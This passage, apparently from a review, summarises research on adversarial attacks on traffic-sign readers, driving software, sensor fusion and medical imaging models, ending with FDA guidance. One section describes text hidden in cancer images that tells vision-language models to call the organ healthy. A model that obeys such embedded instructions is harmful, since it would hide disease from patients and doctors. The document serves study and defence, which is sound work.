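Wang and colleagues calculate the number of looks as d / (v × t), where d is the distance at which the camera can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the system needs to store a sign. They expect two to five looks at normal speeds. With five looks, the same two attacks would succeed 59% and 41% of the time.

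They then recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks against laboratory models, this time giving the attacker the model's parameters.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | White-box success, averaged over frames | White-box success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
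| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack's average success rate over all frames can hide distances at which it works poorly. RP2 worked in almost every frame from more than 20 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car has a good chance of detecting the sign just before reaching it.

With sign memory, the calculated success rates are higher for planting false signs than for hiding real ones. The version of SIB that plants signs succeeds 87.6% of the time when the attacker has the model's parameters and 64.2% on transfer to other models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding. But Wang and colleagues tested only hiding on the real cars, so the rates for false signs have not been checked there. An attacker could also put up an ordinary speed-limit sign in the wrong place, which would presumably fool the car and many drivers too.

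Sign memory probably doesn't explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed a stop sign had it. Successive looks at a sign also aren't really independent, because two frames taken a moment apart are nearly identical. An attack that works in one will often work in the next, which makes hiding a sign easier and planting a fake one harder than the formulas suggest.

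The slow driving also gave the test cars many more chances to detect the sign than they would have on a street. From 50 metres away, a car takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph, but less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. The hiding attacks might therefore do better at normal speeds.

McAfee's tape changed what the camera system read, rather than hiding a sign or adding one. In a car with sign memory, the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, a question Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

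### Whole driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Other ordinary software can also prevent a model's mistake from affecting how the car drives. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three open-source driving programs in the CARLA simulator. The attacker had the parameters of each program's image model but no access to the rest of the program, and could place a printed patch on a road, sign or building.

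Some patches made the model predict the wrong steering, but other parts of the program overrode it. Two of the programs compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. This check might have kept Keen Lab's Tesla out of the oncoming lane. Patches that made the car stop carried over from one program to another more easily than patches that made it swerve. As far as Wong and colleagues know, no vehicle in service uses these programs.

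Nguyen and colleagues tested physical cars, but these were hobby-sized and moved at one or two metres per second. False lane lines from a projector caused large steering errors. The results are weak evidence about road vehicles because the cars had a single camera and no special defences, and because the researchers assumed for most of the other attacks that someone had already broken into the car's software.

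Adding sensors should make a car harder to fool, since a sticker that misleads a camera does not affect radar, but Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can also target the software that merges the sensors' data. In a simulation, they combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to make the system detect objects that were not there. Most of the 48 studies they reviewed tested attacks on one sensor at a time. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

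Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in Keen Lab's report. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, told Beene in 2020 that malicious use was "quite improbable" before there were truly autonomous vehicles, and he hoped manufacturers would have dealt with such flaws by then. His forecast is less reassuring now that driverless taxis are in service.

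## Medical imaging: the 2019 warning in Science and the evidence since

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a three-page policy article in *Science*, argued that the person best placed to fool a medical model may be the one whose job is to supply its images. By contrast, someone who emails malware or puts a sticker on a road is an outsider to the system under attack. The article is mainly about doctors, insurers and drug companies, all of whom can gain when a model gives a particular reading.

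### Who would gain

American insurers process billions of medical claims a year. They usually pay for each service, so doctors earn more by billing for more, and insurers save by rejecting claims. Insurers screen claims with automated fraud detectors that increasingly use machine learning.

Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry, and much of what they report already resembles an evasion attack. In "upcoding", a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed. Other practices are harder to condemn because every code on the claim is true, though the doctor has picked the ones most likely to get it approved. For example, the Endocrine Society, a body for hormone specialists, recommended that doctors not bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It suggested billing instead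 for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

"Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning" predicted that this contest would spread to images. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest clinic might send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checks that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could send the right patient's photograph with a change too small to see. A drug company could also alter the scans taken after treatment so that a regulator's model measures a better result.

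Some people might have kinder motives, such as a doctor who adds certain phrases to a patient's notes to get a badly needed opioid prescription past a risk-scoring model. Insurers could cheat too. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), the preprint behind the *Science* article, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues imagine an insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms the disease, and that alters mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

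The warning was largely a forecast. According to the *Science* article, nobody had yet found cutting-edge adversarial attacks in health care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not approved an AI system to diagnose from images without a clinician until April 2018, and insurers were just beginning to ask for images as proof.

### The 2018 experiments

For the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues used public data to build three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The researchers did not attack any deployed product.

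The researchers tried two kinds of attack. The first applied the fast gradient sign method in 20 small steps, with a tight limit on the change to any pixel, and produced images that looked unaltered. The second added a visible patch computed to work on any image. The black-box versions were transfer attacks. As a control, the researchers also used patches made from ordinary images that the model strongly associated with the wrong answer.

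| Images given to the model | Accuracy, eye | Accuracy, chest | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary-image patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each model chose between two answers, so random guessing would give about 50% accuracy. An accuracy near zero means the attacker got the answer they wanted almost every time. The control patches reduced accuracy much less, so covering part of the image doesn't by itself explain the result.

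The black-box test favoured the attacker because the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Transfer attacks mostly failed against the sign readers of real cars, whose designs the researchers didn't know. But Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical developers tend to adapt the same few public networks and will probably have to publish their designs to win approval. They also point out that hospitals take images in standard positions and with standard exposure. Unlike a sticker on a road sign, an altered scan doesn't have to work from changing distances and angles.

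### When to act

Hardening a medical model against attack lowers its accuracy, which means more wrong diagnoses for honest patients. Finlayson and colleagues therefore asked whether to act at once or wait. They compared this to the choice facing the early internet's designers, who followed the "procrastination principle" and deliberately left many problems for users to solve later. Acting early might produce sturdier systems, but it might also commit regulators to rules based on the wrong threat model. They thought that banning vulnerable models until they were robust could do more harm than good, since the models might improve care for millions of people and robustness was not close.

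They did suggest one cheap step. When a scanner or camera takes an image, it could compute a "hash", a short fingerprint of the file, and store it securely. If anyone later changes even one pixel, the file will no longer match its fingerprint. They thought regulators could add this to the existing rules for hospital laboratories.

A fingerprint protects an image only after it is captured. The preprint describes an eye doctor who attaches a computed patch to the camera lens, so the fingerprint would record an image that was already altered. The *Science* article notes that rotating an image to a particular angle can alone make a model misclassify it, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. The fingerprint also has to be stored outside the clinic's control, or a dishonest clinic could replace it along with the image.

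### Would it be easier to change the record?

Raff and colleagues disagree with the *Science* article, arguing that altering a patient's record is much easier than gaining access to the scan and altering it undetected. They add that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, because an adversarial attack would take a lot of work for little reward.

This is a good objection to the scenario of a hacker breaking into a hospital to change a diagnosis, but it works less well against the dishonest clinic, which already has the image. The clinic can write whatever it likes in the record, which is presumably why an insurer would ask for the image as well. Sending someone else's image is risky because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, and an insurer could compare each one with the patient's earlier images. The clinic therefore needs a genuine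 image of the right patient that the model will misread, which an adversarial example provides.

The clinic would also be less likely to be caught if it altered images of borderline cases. Specialists often disagree about these cases, so a human reviewer who looked at the image might not find the model's answer strange.

The clinic would still face practical difficulties. An insurer could keep its model private, so the clinic would have to build a surrogate or learn from the insurer's decisions, and every test would be a claim submitted in the clinic's name. Here too, there may be an easier method. If the camera angle can change the result, a clinic could take several unaltered photographs and send the most favourable one. The scenario also depends on insurers letting a model decide without a person looking at the image. The preprint calls it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers will require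 a model to confirm some diagnoses, but gives no example of an insurer that did.

### Fooling the model and fooling the doctor

An invisible change to an image affects only the model. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that a doctor looking at the same image may easily catch the attack, because the model's answer won't match what the doctor sees. To fool both the doctor and the model, an attacker has to change the visible evidence of disease.

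In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added or removed signs of cancer in three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fake images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their software cut a small cube out of a scan, filled it with realistic cancerous or healthy tissue, and pasted it back.

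Three radiologists, with two to seven years' experience, then examined 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. In 30 of the scans the researchers had added cancer, and in another 30 they had removed it. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of the first group, and missed the removed cancer in 81 of 90 readings of the second. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition misread all 30 scans with added cancer and 26 of the 30 with cancer removed. (These counts come from the detailed results. The paper's own summary is slightly higher, at 94% of removals for the radiologists and 100% of all altered scans for the model.)

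The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The added cancers still deceived them 60% of the time and the removed cancers 87% of the time, though these rates are rough because there were only five scans of each kind. The warning also led them to suspect some genuine scans.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. In a covert security test at a working hospital, they connected a device to a CT scanner and intercepted and altered scans on its network. They found that hospitals don't commonly encrypt this internal traffic. An intruder with that much access might well be able to change the written report too, as Raff and colleagues would expect. But anyone who looks at the scan again can catch a false report, whereas an altered scan will mislead the next doctor as well.

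These altered scans are more like forgeries than the usual adversarial examples. The image no longer matches the patient, but a model that finds cancer in a scan altered to show cancer has classified the image correctly. Making the model more robust to small perturbations would therefore not help much. A digital fingerprint taken when the scan was captured would reveal the tampering, whether or not the forgery fooled anyone.

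Zhou and colleagues forged mammograms in a similar way, using images from 1,284 women. Their own diagnostic model had correctly classified 363 of the original test images, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer fooled the model in 42 of 44 images, a much higher rate than adding it, which worked in 209 of 319. However, the model was not strong, having recognised only 44 of the 74 genuine cancers before any tampering.

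Zhou and colleagues showed five breast-imaging radiologists a mixture of real and altered mammograms and asked only whether each image was real. The radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After training on 100 pairs of real and altered images, two of the five clearly improved, but the least experienced went from identifying 44% of the fakes to 27%. Since the radiologists weren't asked for a diagnosis, a missed fake doesn't necessarily mean a wrong one. Radiologists on an ordinary working day aren't looking for fakes, though, and would probably catch fewer.

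### Instructions hidden in the image

Vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, have made a simpler attack possible. An attacker can write instructions into a medical image, much as malware authors now hide instructions in their files. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides, and added text telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy. In some versions the text was tiny or almost the same colour as the background, so a person wouldn't easily notice it. The attacker didn't need access to the model's parameters and didn't have to compute a perturbation.

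| Model | Cancers missed, unaltered input | Cancers missed, with hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 33% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. The figures here combine instructions placed in the image, in the accompanying text and in a preceding image. Almost invisible text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Telling the models to behave ethically reduced the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't protect the other three.

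All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. They were general-purpose products that missed many cancers even without an attack, so hospitals had good reason not to rely on them for diagnosis. A doctor who looked at the images would still have seen the tumours. The danger is greatest when the model's report replaces a doctor's examination of the images, or when a busy doctor reads the report first and believes it.

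None of these four research groups tested a medical device that a regulator had cleared, so their success rates don't apply directly to the products hospitals buy. They also don't document a real fraud that used an adversarial example. Finlayson and colleagues describe older kinds of fraud, such as upcoding and the more than 3,000 unnecessary surgical procedures for which a Florida dermatologist went to prison. Raff and colleagues wrote in 2023 that health institutions did not yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks.

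### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when seeking permission to sell an AI-enabled device. The cybersecurity section lists "model evasion" among seven kinds of risk. The agency wants manufacturers to explain how their security testing suits the model's risks. At a minimum, it expects penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device, and fuzz testing, in which they feed it malformed inputs.

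Neither test is designed to find adversarial examples. An altered X-ray is a well-formed file, so a device could handle every malformed input safely and still misread the X-ray. To counter evasion, the FDA suggests training the model on attacked inputs and checking strictly that inputs look as expected. It asks manufacturers who use such training to report any loss of accuracy and how they manage it, which is the trade-off that worried Finlayson and colleagues. The draft also mentions cryptographic hashes as a protection against poisoning, though they could equally reveal an image altered after capture.

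The draft is not binding. According to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber, it was still a draft in late October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA updated its general cybersecurity guidance for medical devices in 2026, but those recommendations are not binding either (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026). Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes some cybersecurity duties law, but only for devices that meet the act's definition of a "cyber device".

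Even final guidance might not apply to the model that Finlayson and colleagues worried about most. Health care uses AI for financial and administrative work as well as medical care, and the FDA regulates only some of this AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A model that an insurer uses only to approve or reject claims would probably fall outside the device rules, even if it analyzes the same images as a diagnostic product.
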